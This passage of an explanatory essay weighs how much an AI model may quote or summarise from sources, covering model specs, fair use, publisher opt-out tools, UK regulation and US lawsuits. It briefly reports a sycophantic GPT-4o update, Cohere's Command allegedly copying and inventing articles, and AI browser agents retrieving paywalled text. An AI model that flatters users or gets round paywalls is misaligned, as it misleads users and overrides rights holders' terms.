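The passages that Slobodkin and colleagues' system cited were similar in length, roughly 36 words for each sentence of a long answer and 56 for each sentence of a summary. The amount of text needed varies. For one query, Recski and colleagues selected a single 92-character sentence from a 4,700-character description of an algorithm, but kept about three quarters of another paper's introductory section. Some claims have no suitable sentence to quote. For example, to support the statement that no US president was ever an AI researcher, an assistant would have to list every president's occupations.

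An assistant seldom needs to quote a whole paragraph, unless the user asks for a full clause or provision. But a 14-word limit is often too low for even one full sentence.

The number of quotations causes more conflict than their length. Anthropic's extracted instructions allowed one quotation per source, but a reader who wants to check everything needs one for each claim. To support every statement in the bare ferry answer, an assistant would have to quote four of the report's five sentences, which is nearly the whole text. An assistant can avoid this by quoting only when the exact wording matters, the claim is surprising, or the reader is likely to act on the claim.

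## The case for judging each use by its purpose and effect

An assistant that quotes only when the exact wording matters is already judging what a quotation is for. Some people would make that judgment the whole rule, because they believe no fixed limit on length suits every case. They think that before copying anything, the assistant should consider why the user needs the words, whether a shorter extract would do, and whether the answer would replace the source. US courts weigh similar questions when they apply the four fair-use factors.

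The right amount to quote can vary even for a single page. A reader who asks for the date of the Harlow Bay ferry's last crossing needs no quotation. Someone who doubts that the council leader was so blunt needs to see her 12 words. A student studying how newspapers covered the closure may need the whole sentence about the bus, which a 14-word limit would cut short.

A fixed limit can also be too generous. Many haiku in English have fewer than 15 words, so a 15-word limit that stops an assistant from quoting one long sentence of a novel would still let it print a whole poem.

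### OpenAI's rule on creators

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, comes fairly close to this view. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) includes a rule called "Respect creators and their rights". It has root authority, the highest level, so neither users nor developers who build on OpenAI's models can switch it off. In one sentence, the rule requires the assistant to respect creators, their work and their intellectual property rights while trying to be helpful. OpenAI sets no word limit and doesn't define respect.

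Readers have to infer most of the meaning from two examples. In the first, a user asks for the lyrics of a copyrighted song. The approved reply declines to provide the "full lyrics" and offers to analyze the song's themes, which suggests that a line or two might be acceptable. In the second, a user sends a link to a 2020 news article about COVID and asks to see it. The approved reply explains that the assistant can't bypass paywalls and asks what the user wants to know about that period. This example is about access, so it doesn't show how much the assistant may copy from an article that anyone can open.

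The rule was already in the first draft of the Model Spec, which OpenAI announced in May 2024 in *Introducing the Model Spec*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noticed the gap at the time, writing in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that printing a whole song clearly goes too far, but asking how much description is acceptable.

The rule is also stricter than its wording suggests. OpenAI lists it under "restricted content", where it allows no exceptions for informational or historical purposes, or for a "good cause" such as research. A musicologist with an excellent reason for wanting a full lyric should therefore get the same refusal as anyone else. The assistant can judge how much copying would be disrespectful, but the user's purpose can't justify exceeding that amount.

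### Text that the user supplies

OpenAI makes one exception, for text that a user puts directly into the conversation. The assistant should translate, paraphrase, summarise, reformat or correct this text on request, even if the result would otherwise be restricted. OpenAI reasons that people who already have a text can do little extra harm with a transformed copy, and that many other tools could do the same. It also tells the assistant to assume that users have the right to supply the text, because OpenAI's terms of use forbid them to violate other people's rights.

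The assistant must not add restricted material to what the user provides. If someone pastes the first verse of a famous song, the assistant may correct the spelling but should not supply the second verse.

The exception doesn't allow the assistant to use an address, reference or title from the user to fetch restricted text and then transform it. A subscriber who pastes in a newspaper article can have all of it translated into Polish, but one who sends only the link presumably can't, even though both have paid to read it. Unlike pasted text, a link doesn't show the assistant that the user already has the words, only that they know where to find them.

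This test is easy to apply. It would help the songwriter whom an assistant following Anthropic's Fable 5.1 prompt might turn away, but also someone who pastes in a chapter of a pirated novel. OpenAI accepts that risk, partly because the model often lacks the context to tell these users apart.

### Revisions since October 2025

OpenAI has revised the Spec at least three times since then. The December 2025 and August 2026 entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* cover guidance for teenagers, unsupported premises and other subjects, but don't mention creators' rights. The largest revision came on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values because capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

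Care, one of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec, includes "following relevant social and professional norms", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Editors and scholars have norms for quotation, so a model could reasonably draw on them when the Spec doesn't cover a case.

Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. However, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of the law when it explains what root rules are for, which could affect copying. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach a model little about hard cases. The lyrics example from 2024 has the same weakness.

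OpenAI can also change what its products do without much warning to users in the Spec. The Spider's Web article *Chciałam tekst jak od Sapkowskiego czy Miłosza. ChatGPT* (2026) reported in July that ChatGPT would still write a crime story or a poem, but no longer in the style of a particular author. The two examples about lyrics and paywalls would hardly have led a reader to expect this restriction on imitation.

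### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, explains how the company wants its models to act and why. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to care about creators' rights and not to help anyone infringe them, while recognizing that most engagement with existing works, such as analysis, brief quotation and parody, can be legitimate and valuable. Like OpenAI, Anthropic sets no numerical limit there on how much Claude may reproduce.

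Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue. A model trained on the constitution is supposed to weigh the creator's interest against the value of the user's work, which is close to judging each use by its purpose and effect. The stricter limits in some of Anthropic's system prompts are hard to reconcile with that. A company may want a model to have good judgment but not want to rely on it in a product that answers millions of people.

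### How human quoters decide

Scholars and journalists have quoted other people's work for centuries, mostly without counting words. In the United States, some have written down what they consider reasonable. Patricia Aufderheide and Peter Jaszi of American University helped several professions draft codes of best practice in fair use, including one for communication scholars in 2010 and a set of principles for journalists in 2013. Members of each profession discussed the situations they met most often, and the codes record where they agreed.

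Two questions recur in the codes: whether the new use has a different purpose from the original or repeats the work for the same purpose, and whether the amount is appropriate to that purpose. The journalists' principles cover situations such as quoting a document to prove a claim and showing part of a film to review it. They set limits for each, such as taking no more than the point requires and giving credit. A 2011 poetry code lets critics quote as much as their criticism justifies, which for a haiku may well be the whole poem.

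Publishers do use numerical limits. Many ask their authors to get permission for any prose quotation longer than a few hundred words, and for almost any line of a song. For many years, the British Society of Authors and Publishers Association treated a single prose extract of up to 400 words, or several shorter extracts totalling up to 800, as fair for criticism or review. For poetry, the limit was 40 lines, if that was no more than a quarter of the poem. Many scientific publishers have agreed to let one another's authors reuse extracts of up to 400 words from an article or chapter free of charge.

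These thresholds are customs that appear in no US statute, and the US Copyright Office tells the public that no set number of words is automatically safe. An agreement between scientific publishers binds only the publishers that signed it. A press that tells its authors to seek permission above 300 words is choosing how much legal risk and paperwork to accept, and the owner of the quoted book may never have agreed to that figure. Courts can also be stricter or more lenient. In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation*, a magazine that had printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs. In other cases, courts have accepted the copying of whole works.

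The figures also suit books better than web pages. A 400-word extract is less than half a percent of a 90,000-word book, but the same number of words may be an entire news story. An assistant that adopted the book publishers' limit could copy many web pages in full.

### The Associated Press and the bloggers

In June 2008, the Associated Press, a news agency, sent takedown notices over seven items on the Drudge Retort, a website where users posted links and comments. Rogers Cadenhead, who ran the site, replied that the blog entries among them quoted only 33 to 79 words each. Other bloggers were furious, and some called for a boycott of the agency's stories.

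The AP soon conceded that it had been heavy-handed and promised to work out guidelines for bloggers. Critics found that it was charging $12.50 through its online licensing form for an extract of 5 to 25 words. The agency and Cadenhead settled their dispute within days, but the dispute did not produce a generally accepted word count.

The disputed blog extracts would all have broken a 15-word limit, but were far below the book publishers' 400 words. Yet 79 words may be a fifth of a short news report, and the opening sentences usually contain most of the news. The bloggers could answer that they posted the extracts for discussion and linked to the originals. Deciding who was right about a particular post would require looking at what it quoted, what it added, and whether its readers still had a reason to open the story.

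### Three requests

Suppose a book reviewer asks for a 150-word paragraph from a new novel to discuss its prose. The reviewer's purpose is criticism, and a few words can't show how a paragraph builds. The extract is one six-hundredth of a 90,000-word novel, too little to substitute for the book, so a 15-word limit would block it without protecting sales. The assistant should provide the paragraph if it has access to the text. If it would have to rely on memory, it should ask the reviewer to paste the passage in, because a misquotation in a published review would embarrass the reviewer and misrepresent the novelist.

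A student's request for the whole of a modern sonnet for an essay is a harder case. Studying a poem is a good purpose, but the poem is also what its publisher sells. A student writing about the metre probably needs only a few lines at a time. The old British guideline would allow three full lines, a quarter of the sonnet's 14 rounded down. An assistant could quote the lines under discussion, describe the rest, and link to an authorised copy, which many poets and publishers put online. If the poem is out of copyright, the assistant should print all of it. If the student pastes the poem in, the assistant can go through it line by line.

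People who judge by purpose will still disagree about this student. Under the poetry code, a close reading of every line might justify quoting the whole poem. But that code is for critics who publish the poem with their commentary, and the student has asked only for the poem.

A user who sends a link and asks for the body of a news story has the weakest claim to a full copy. The copy would serve the same purpose as the original and leave the user no reason to visit the newspaper's site. The assistant should answer the user's questions about the story, quote a sentence if its wording is important, and provide the link. A blind user whose screen reader doesn't work on the page has a much better reason to ask. Both requests would get the same answer under a word limit, though the assistant may also be unable to tell them apart unless the user explains.

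### Inconsistent judgment and persuasive users

A model that weighs each request may answer the same request differently on different days or when a user rephrases it. OpenAI concedes part of this objection. It says a model could in theory work out many of the Spec's default instructions from broader principles, but that doing so during a conversation is impractical and makes the model less predictable. It also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

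Users can also argue with the model, and anyone can claim to be a reviewer. A sycophantic model, meaning one that agrees with users too readily, will accept the claim. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, although OpenAI's Spec prohibited this. GPT-4o is no longer in ChatGPT, but the tendency has been hard to remove. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists a change in October 2026 to make GPT-6 less flattering for some users.

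Inconsistency helps persistent users in particular. If a model wrongly agrees to print a full song in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting the song at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

Supporters can reply that the assistant shouldn't rely much on what users say about themselves. OpenAI already takes this approach to political persuasion, where the assistant refuses to tailor an argument to a voter's personal details even when the user claims to be that voter, because anyone could claim that. OpenAI also tells the assistant not to let a user's commands or moral appeals change how it interprets higher-ranking rules. For copying, the assistant can give more weight to facts it can observe, such as the length of the extract, whether it is the whole work, and whether the user supplied it. Giving someone one paragraph of a novel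 does almost no harm even if they falsely claim to be a reviewer, while a whole news story fully substitutes for the original even if the user really is a professor. The assistant then needs to rely on the stated purpose only for cases in between, such as several stanzas of a long poem.

This reply works well for the reviewer and the news reader, but it gives up some of the flexibility that made the view attractive, because it brings back rough limits on length. Editors do the same when they let short quotations pass and look harder at long ones. The student with the sonnet would usually get a few lines, no matter how good the essay was.

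The calculation about repeated attempts is also a weaker objection than it looks. A fixed limit has the same weakness if the model has to enforce it, though a separate program can count words and block the answer. Few people will ask 20 times for a song they can find on a lyrics site in a few seconds. Publishers have more to fear from the very large number of readers who ask once, and an assistant's ordinary behaviour affects them far more than its rare mistakes do.

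## The case for letting the source's owner decide

Many publishers think that whoever paid for the reporting should set the terms on which an assistant shows it. On this view, the right amount to copy is whatever the owner has licensed, which may be the full text or none of it. A fixed limit, a preference for quotation and case-by-case judgment all leave that decision to someone other than the owner.

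Part of the publishers' argument is about money. When the New York Times licensed its work to Amazon in May 2025, its chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, told staff that the deal fitted the company's long-held principle that good journalism is worth paying for. John Ridding, then chief executive of the Financial Times, made a similar point about its 2024 agreement with OpenAI.

Publishers also argue that using their work in AI answers requires their consent. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority asked for their views before it regulated Google's AI answers, and summarised them in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Corint Media, which manages rights for German publishers and broadcasters, said that publishers had let Google crawl their pages so that it could display and link to them in search results, and that AI answers go beyond this. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail,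 wanted Google to get explicit consent first. Guardian Media Group objected that people aren't free to use information for any purpose just because it is publicly available.

The argument from cost also applies to paraphrases. The Harlow Bay newspaper would have paid a reporter to sit through the council meeting, and learning that the vote was 7 to 4 cost far more than writing the sentence. If that expense gives the newspaper a say over its wording, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also have a say over a paraphrase. Copyright doesn't protect the facts, but many of the tools publishers use restrict the use of those facts in practice, because an assistant that can't read a page can't restate it.

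### What each tool controls

Website owners can state their terms in several ways, but few of these can express a length.

| Tool | What the owner controls | Can it set a length? |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which automated visitors may fetch which pages | No |
| Google-Extended | Use of a site to train Google's Gemini models and to answer questions in the Gemini app | No |
| nosnippet | Whether Google may use a page's text in previews and AI answers | Zero only |
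| max-snippet | How much of a page's text Google may use in previews and AI answers | Yes, in characters |
| Search generative AI control | Whether a site appears in AI answers within Google Search | No |
| Really Simple Licensing | Permitted uses and their price | Only in a separate written licence |
| IETF draft preferences | Permitted categories of use | No |
| Licence deal | Whatever the two sides agree | Yes |

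Robots.txt lets a site's owner set separate rules for each crawler. A newspaper can block GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and still allow OpenAI's search crawler. But the file has no effect on what a company does with a page after fetching it, and some assistants fetch pages without ever requesting the file.

Owners can block the name Google-Extended in robots.txt, but this doesn't control whether a page appears in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, or in AI Mode, its conversational search, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now*. The nosnippet tag keeps a page's text out of both, but it also removes the preview under the page's ordinary search result.

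With max-snippet, an owner sets the maximum number of characters Google can use. If the Harlow Bay newspaper set it to 64, Google could use just enough text for Maren Oakes's remark and its full stop. Google would still choose which 64 characters to use, although the newspaper could exclude passages with the related data-nosnippet tag. The setting also limits how much of the page's text Google's model receives, so, unlike a 15-word quotation limit, it restricts paraphrase as well as quotation. However, it also shortens the ordinary preview, which may make people less likely to click.

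A site's settings don't always reflect its owner's decisions. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that speakers at an industry event urged publishers to experiment with Google's new AI controls. The article's own page on Press Gazette sets max-snippet to −1, which lets Google show as much text as it likes. Press Gazette runs on WordPress, and a popular WordPress add-on inserts that value by default, so the site's editors may never have considered it.

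Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, also lets owners set prices. Reddit, Yahoo, Ziff Davis and other companies backed it when it launched in September 2025. The owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a machine-readable licence file. In that file, the owner can allow search but forbid AI answers, for example, or ask for payment each time a crawler fetches a page or an answer draws on it, or ask only for credit. RSL's standard vocabulary has no field for a word limit, but the file can link to a written licence that sets one.

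The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, began work in 2025 on a common way for owners to express preferences about AI. Its drafts that year let owners allow or refuse broad categories of use, such as training and search. Short excerpts that help people choose between search results counted as part of search, but the drafts set no maximum length for them.

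### Deals that allow excerpts

A contract can be as specific as both sides want. The Financial Times agreed that ChatGPT could show attributed summaries, quotations and links. The Guardian's 2025 agreement with OpenAI covers short summaries and extracts from articles, with credit. The New York Times deal lets Amazon display summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa.

The companies didn't specify in their announcements how many words count as short. Readers therefore can't tell whether an assistant quoted one sentence because that was all they needed or because the contract allowed no more. They also can't tell whether the assistant chose a newspaper's article because it was the best source or because the company had already paid for it.

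Licensing deals between content owners and AI companies show that owners will permit quotation on terms they like, and that the companies will pay for it. They are weaker evidence of what an excerpt is worth, because a single contract may also cover training, access to archives and use of the company's software. An assistant that follows such contracts also needs to know each page's terms when it answers. A company can attach the terms to pages it retrieves from a partner, but this is much harder for the millions of sites it has no contract with.

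### The UK's requirement for Google

Until 2026, owners could not leave Google's AI answers without giving up their ordinary previews or their place in search. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Google had "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to set rules for Google's conduct. Its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, issued on 3 June 2026, requires Google to let publishers keep pages collected for search out of both training and grounding (giving a model source text to answer from). Google must also credit the pages it does use clearly and accurately, give users a clear way to reach them, and provide data on how people engage with them. It may not penalise publishers for opting out, for example by ranking them lower.

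Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding. The rules apply to answers shown to people in the UK, but owners anywhere can benefit.

Google began testing its control in June and had extended it to some accounts outside the UK by July. According to Google's help page *Search generative AI control*, every site is included unless its owner changes the setting. Google won't use an excluded site's text for AI answers in search or link to the site from those answers. An owner therefore can't use the control to allow just one attributed sentence and a link. The CMA's notice doesn't require that option, and it doesn't limit how much Google may copy from a site that remains included.

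Some publishers wanted to know what they would lose before trying Google's AI opt-out. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*, reports that the Daily Mail and the review site Trusted Reviews were waiting for the click data due on 3 December. Google's earlier reports showed how often a site appeared in AI features but not how often people clicked.

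Publishers that opt out may also lose news links as well as their place in AI answers. Google sometimes places Top Stories, its row of news links, inside an AI Overview. NewzDash, a company that tracks news in search, found this in 15.5% of the US results with Top Stories that it tracked and 17.46% of those in the UK, according to Search Engine Journal. NewzDash's founder expects publishers that opt out to lose these placements. Google hasn't confirmed this, and NewzDash hasn't published its sample sizes.

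The CMA turned down several requests to go further. Some publishers wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the CMA thought these were unnecessary and would add complexity. Many also wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, which the CMA considered comparably effective but less proportionate. It also left Google free to use open-source datasets, even if they contain pages whose owners have opted out.

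Google objected too, arguing that separate controls for training and grounding outside search would let publishers keep the traffic from AI answers while refusing the training that makes those answers possible. It also said page-level controls would require constant re-crawling, but the CMA had seen no evidence of this.

The CMA hasn't required Google to pay for content, but in July 2026 its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told a House of Lords committee that the regulator was ready to work on payment if the new controls didn't secure a fair exchange of value.

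Turkey has gone further on price, at least formally. Rijo (2026) reports in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* that Turkey's Competition Board adopted interim measures on 8 October 2026 and opened a full investigation. Google must let news publishers decide on AI use of their content without losing visibility elsewhere in its services, must not discriminate among them, and must reflect the economic value of their content. The announcement gives no deadline or technical method, so it isn't yet clear what Google has to build or pay.

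### Signs, barriers and browser agents

Outside such rules, an owner's stated wishes may have little legal force. Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag and Mashable, sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that OpenAI had illegally bypassed the publisher's robots.txt files. US law forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. In December 2025 Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed the robots.txt claim. He compared robots.txt to a sign that asks visitors to keep off the grass but doesn't stop them from walking on it. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI's copying infringed copyright.

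The ruling gives publishers a reason to replace requests with barriers, such as logins and software that blocks crawlers. But these barriers work poorly against agents that operate a web browser for the user. In October 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review reported that two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, had retrieved the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article from MIT Technology Review. The same companies' ordinary chat assistants responded that they couldn't access it.

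A website can't easily distinguish an AI agent working in a browser from a person using Chrome. Some paywalls send the whole article to the browser and cover it with a pop-up, so an agent can read the text underneath. Publishers can prevent this by withholding the text until a subscriber logs in, but an agent working in that subscriber's browser can still read it.

An AI agent should treat a paywalled article differently depending on whether its user has paid for it. An agent that reads the text beneath a pop-up for someone who hasn't paid gets around the owner's terms, even if the paywall was badly built. Reading for a subscriber is closer to reading an article the user has pasted in, since the words are already on that person's screen. The publisher may reply that it sold a subscription to one reader and gave an AI company no right to process or store the text. That objection is reasonable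 against storing the article or showing it to other customers, but much weaker against summarising it for the person who paid.

### Critics need no permission

Reviewers and scholars have long quoted without asking permission. If they had needed it, a publisher could have refused anyone who disliked the book. An assistant that strictly followed owners' terms might also refuse to give a reviewer a paragraph they could lawfully copy out by hand.

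Publishers can answer that most people who ask an assistant about the news aren't writing criticism. Someone who asks why a ferry is closing wants the newspaper's information, and the assistant isn't making an argument about the article that a quotation would support. This is a good reason to give owners more control over routine news answers, but it doesn't justify letting them veto a reviewer's quotation. Owners' terms are easier to defend when they allow more than a critic could use without permission, such as a full article, than when they allow less.

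### Owners with something to hide

The CMA defines a publisher as "any party that makes content available on the web". That includes newspapers, but also drug companies, political parties and airlines. Once page-level controls are available, a manufacturer could keep its product pages in Google's AI answers and withdraw the page about a recall.

The recall page would still appear in ordinary search results, where journalists could find and quote it, and an assistant could describe the recall from their reports. But the reader would then get a second-hand account of a document whose exact wording matters, perhaps because it lists the affected serial numbers. That could do much more harm than a paraphrased restaurant review.

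One remedy would be for assistants to respect owners' limits on quoting journalism and creative work, but not on quoting laws, safety notices and public statements by companies or politicians. The control in Google Search can't make this distinction, because it works by site and, from March, by page. Someone at the AI company, or the model, would have to decide which pages the public needs to see quoted, a judgment of purpose that owner control was supposed to make unnecessary.

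### Sites too small to negotiate

A village newsletter can't employ lawyers to negotiate with Amazon, as The New York Times can. Even large publishers may find it hard to refuse. Some respondents told the CMA that AI Overviews are so prominent that publishers may feel unable to leave them. According to Tobitt, Google has also threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opt out. The examples in the CMA's ban on penalties concern search results, so it isn't clear whether losing a paid deal would count.

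Refusing is also less effective when other sites cover the same events. Google warns owners that content from other sites will still be available and may look similar to theirs. If the Harlow Bay newspaper opts out, its wording is protected, but a website that rewrote its ferry report could supply the answer and get the link and the credit for the newspaper's reporting. A publisher with material nobody else can match, such as original product tests, has a stronger position.

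Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, two researchers who responded to the CMA, argue that an opt-out will be ineffective. They say unequal bargaining power undermined the EU's right for press publishers, and they drew on that experience in proposing mandatory licensing. The CMA still expects its controls to improve publishers' bargaining position.

Small owners could also bargain together. The RSL Collective aims to negotiate and collect royalties for its members, much as music societies do for songwriters. The newsletter would then not have to negotiate with each AI company itself. But this can bring in money only if those companies agree to pay, and a collective has little leverage if the companies can get the same facts elsewhere.

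Many small owners will never open the settings, so the default will apply to them. DMG Media and the Music Publishers Association wanted Google to leave sites out of its AI until the owners agreed. That would protect owners who don't know the control exists. It would also exclude the pages of hobbyists, charities and local councils that would gladly let an assistant quote them but have never thought to say so.

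## What copyright law allows

A website's owner can ask for almost any terms, but copyright law determines which uses need the owner's permission. The United States, the European Union and Japan all let people reuse some protected text without a licence, though none of them sets a word count that is always safe.

### Facts and expression

Copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts themselves. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court ruled for a publisher that had copied names and numbers from a telephone company's directory, because the work of collecting facts doesn't make them anyone's property.

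Anyone may report that the Harlow Bay councillors voted 7 to 4 and that the ferry loses £1.4 million a year. The newspaper's copyright covers its reporter's phrasing and, to a smaller extent, the choice and order of the facts. US courts won't protect the wording of a fact that can be stated in only a few ways, a rule lawyers call merger, because protecting it would give the wording's owner control of the fact.

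The newspaper printed Maren Oakes's remark but didn't write it, so it generally can't claim copyright in those 12 words. Publishers seem to accept this. According to PPC Land, The New York Times and the Daily News group removed quoted material before comparing their articles with the copies held by OpenAI and Microsoft. The 48-word ferry answer that quotes Oakes may therefore copy none of the newspaper's own expression, although it breaks a strict ban on quotation.

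The Times and the Daily News group tried to protect the reporting itself by accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of unfair competition by free-riding on time-sensitive news. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in an April opinion (Southern District of New York, 2025), and the publishers can't bring it again.

In a copyright claim over an AI assistant's answer, a US judge first asks whether the answer is substantially similar to the protected parts of the source. If it isn't, the claim fails, and the AI company doesn't need to argue fair use.

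### The four factors

Fair use is a defence, so the company relying on it has to prove it. Judges weigh four factors together.

One factor in fair use is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts favour a "transformative" use, meaning one with a different purpose from the original. A media scholar who quotes a newspaper's ferry report to criticise its tone has a different purpose. An assistant that prints the report for someone who wants the news serves much the same purpose as the newspaper.

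Judges also look at the nature of the work, and allow more copying from published, factual writing than from poems, novels or unpublished work. They consider what share of the original the user took and how important that part was.

The last factor is the effect on the market for the work. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court told judges to consider what would happen if many people did the same thing. This somewhat supports the argument that the harm from small excerpts adds up. But only harm from replacing the author's expression counts, and a reader who gets only the facts hasn't received any of that expression.

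### Short extracts in court

*The Nation* lost its Supreme Court case over Gerald Ford's memoirs after quoting about 300 words, only 0.15% of a manuscript of about 200,000. The majority thought the magazine had taken the heart of the book, including passages on Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon. *Time* magazine, which had agreed to pay for the first excerpts, cancelled its article and withheld $12,500. The Court also gave heavy weight to the fact that the memoirs were unpublished. An assistant that quotes a public web page isn't publishing the text before its owner does, so the fact that hurt *The Nation* most doesn't apply.

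Google scanned millions of whole books without permission, made them searchable, and showed searchers "snippets" of about an eighth of a page. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that this was fair use. Google showed at most three snippets from a book for each search. It permanently hid one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, so that nobody could piece the book together. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines might be all a reader wanted. The plaintiffs' researchers searched for weeks and recovered no more than 16% of any book, in scattered pieces.

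The judges accepted that Google would cost authors some sales. They gave the example of a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds the year in a snippet and never buys the biography. That loss didn't count, because the student wanted a fact and the biographer's copyright doesn't cover facts.

In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a federal judge in New York ruled against Meltwater, a media-monitoring company that showed extracts of similar length. Meltwater sent its subscribers the headline of each relevant article, up to 300 characters of the opening, and about 140 more around the search term, which could have covered most of the ferry report. The judge found that it had taken between 4.5% and 61% of each article at issue. Its customers used the extracts to follow the news, a service that the Associated Press also sold through licences, and hardly ever clicked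 through to the articles.

The length of the extract explains little about these results. A three-line snippet helps a searcher decide whether to get a 300-page book, but the first three lines of a news report often contain the story. Google's win does give some support to fixed limits, because the judges relied on the restrictions that kept users from assembling much of a book from snippets. But besides setting numerical limits, Google also judged which kinds of book a snippet could replace.

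### Cohere's summaries

*Advance Local Media v. Cohere* applies these ideas to an assistant that retrieves pages when it answers. The publishers include Condé Nast, The Atlantic, Forbes and The Guardian, according to the News/Media Alliance, their trade group. Cohere sells its Command models to businesses. The publishers alleged that Command retrieved their articles and returned full copies, long excerpts or "substitutive summaries", meaning summaries that readers could use instead of the articles. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* adds that, with retrieval switched off, Command often responded to a request for a particular article by inventing one under the publisher's name.

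The publishers attached 75 examples spanning 125 pages. They described 50 as including verbatim copies and the other 25 as mixing verbatim copying with close paraphrase. In one, Command allegedly responded to the prompt "Tell me about the unknowability of the undecided voter" by copying eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes.

Cohere asked Judge Colleen McMahon to dismiss the claims over summaries but not, at this stage, the claims over full copies. It argued that Command had put "abstracted facts" into new sentences. It said the summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, and that any wording they shared was too little to infringe. It cited a 1999 Second Circuit decision, *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline*, for the idea that copying about a fifth of an article is usually acceptable and copying well over half usually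 isn't.

McMahon denied Cohere's partial motion to dismiss on 13 November 2025. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cohere loses its partial motion to dismiss* quotes her reasons at length. She noted that Command had allegedly copied whole paragraphs in the examples, which contradicted Cohere's claim that it took only facts. She also noted that the 1999 judges had expressly declined to turn their percentages into a rule, because infringement doesn't depend on a "simple word count". A court has to consider both how long the copied parts are and what they contribute to the work.

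The ruling only lets the publishers' case continue. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the complaint's facts are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. Cohere can still dispute the examples and argue fair use. The publishers' own investigators wrote the prompts, and Cohere says they broke its terms of service to get the results. McMahon thought this was irrelevant for now. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* argues that it should matter a good deal later, because copying that appears only under hostile prompting is weak evidence of what happens in ordinary use.

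The same commentary raises the possibility that Cohere meant its argument to cover only answers without copied passages. If so, McMahon did not fully address that argument. Her ruling shows that calling an answer a summary won't protect it when it contains pasted paragraphs. We can infer much less from it about summaries that a model writes entirely in its own words, although she took seriously the allegation that Command had imitated the articles' organisation and style.

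McMahon also let the publishers argue that Cohere was liable for helping its users infringe because it knew or had reason to know what they were doing. That part of her ruling now looks weaker. MLex's *OpenAI say newspapers don't have triable US copyright case* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a June 2026 motion in its own litigation, quoted a recent Supreme Court decision that requires a company to have encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. The claim that Cohere itself made infringing copies doesn't depend on this test.

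### Summaries of news and of novels

Stein had reached a different result on news summaries seven months earlier. The Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes *Mother Jones*, complained about "abridgments" of its articles by ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, most of them detailed bullet-point lists. Stein found that they differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. Cohere later borrowed the same words for its defence. Because the abridgments arranged and phrased the facts differently, Stein concluded that no reasonable jury could find them substantially similar to the articles. He permanently dismissed this part of the case without needing to consider fair use.

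Both judges sit in the same court and apply the same law, but they ruled on different outputs. The bullet points Stein considered restated the articles, while several of Command's answers reproduced them. Although Stein's decision covers only the summaries in one exhibit, its reasoning would protect most short factual answers, including the 35-word version of the ferry story.

Novels are different because the author invents what happens in them. In October 2025, Stein let a group of authors pursue OpenAI over ChatGPT's summaries of their books. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two outputs about the work of George R.R. Martin, who wrote *A Game of Thrones*. Copyright can cover a novel's plot, characters and setting as well as its sentences. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over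 ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) explains that Stein thought a jury could find that the summaries had taken enough of these to be substantially similar. In a footnote, he distinguished his earlier ruling on news summaries, which he said had repeated only elements that nobody owns.

Matthew Sag, a law professor, thinks this goes too far. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* reports his warning that the reasoning would make short summaries of fiction presumptively infringing and put thousands of Wikipedia entries at risk. Stein left fair use undecided, and an encyclopaedia or a reviewer would have a strong claim to it. But Sag is right that a defence someone has to prove in court protects people less than a rule that the summary never infringed. A quotation limit doesn't help here, because ChatGPT could retell Martin's plot without using any of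 his phrases.

### The copy behind the answer

The company that runs an assistant copies each page it fetches before the model writes anything. It may need a licence or an exception for that copy, even if the model rewords the source and users never see a sentence of it.

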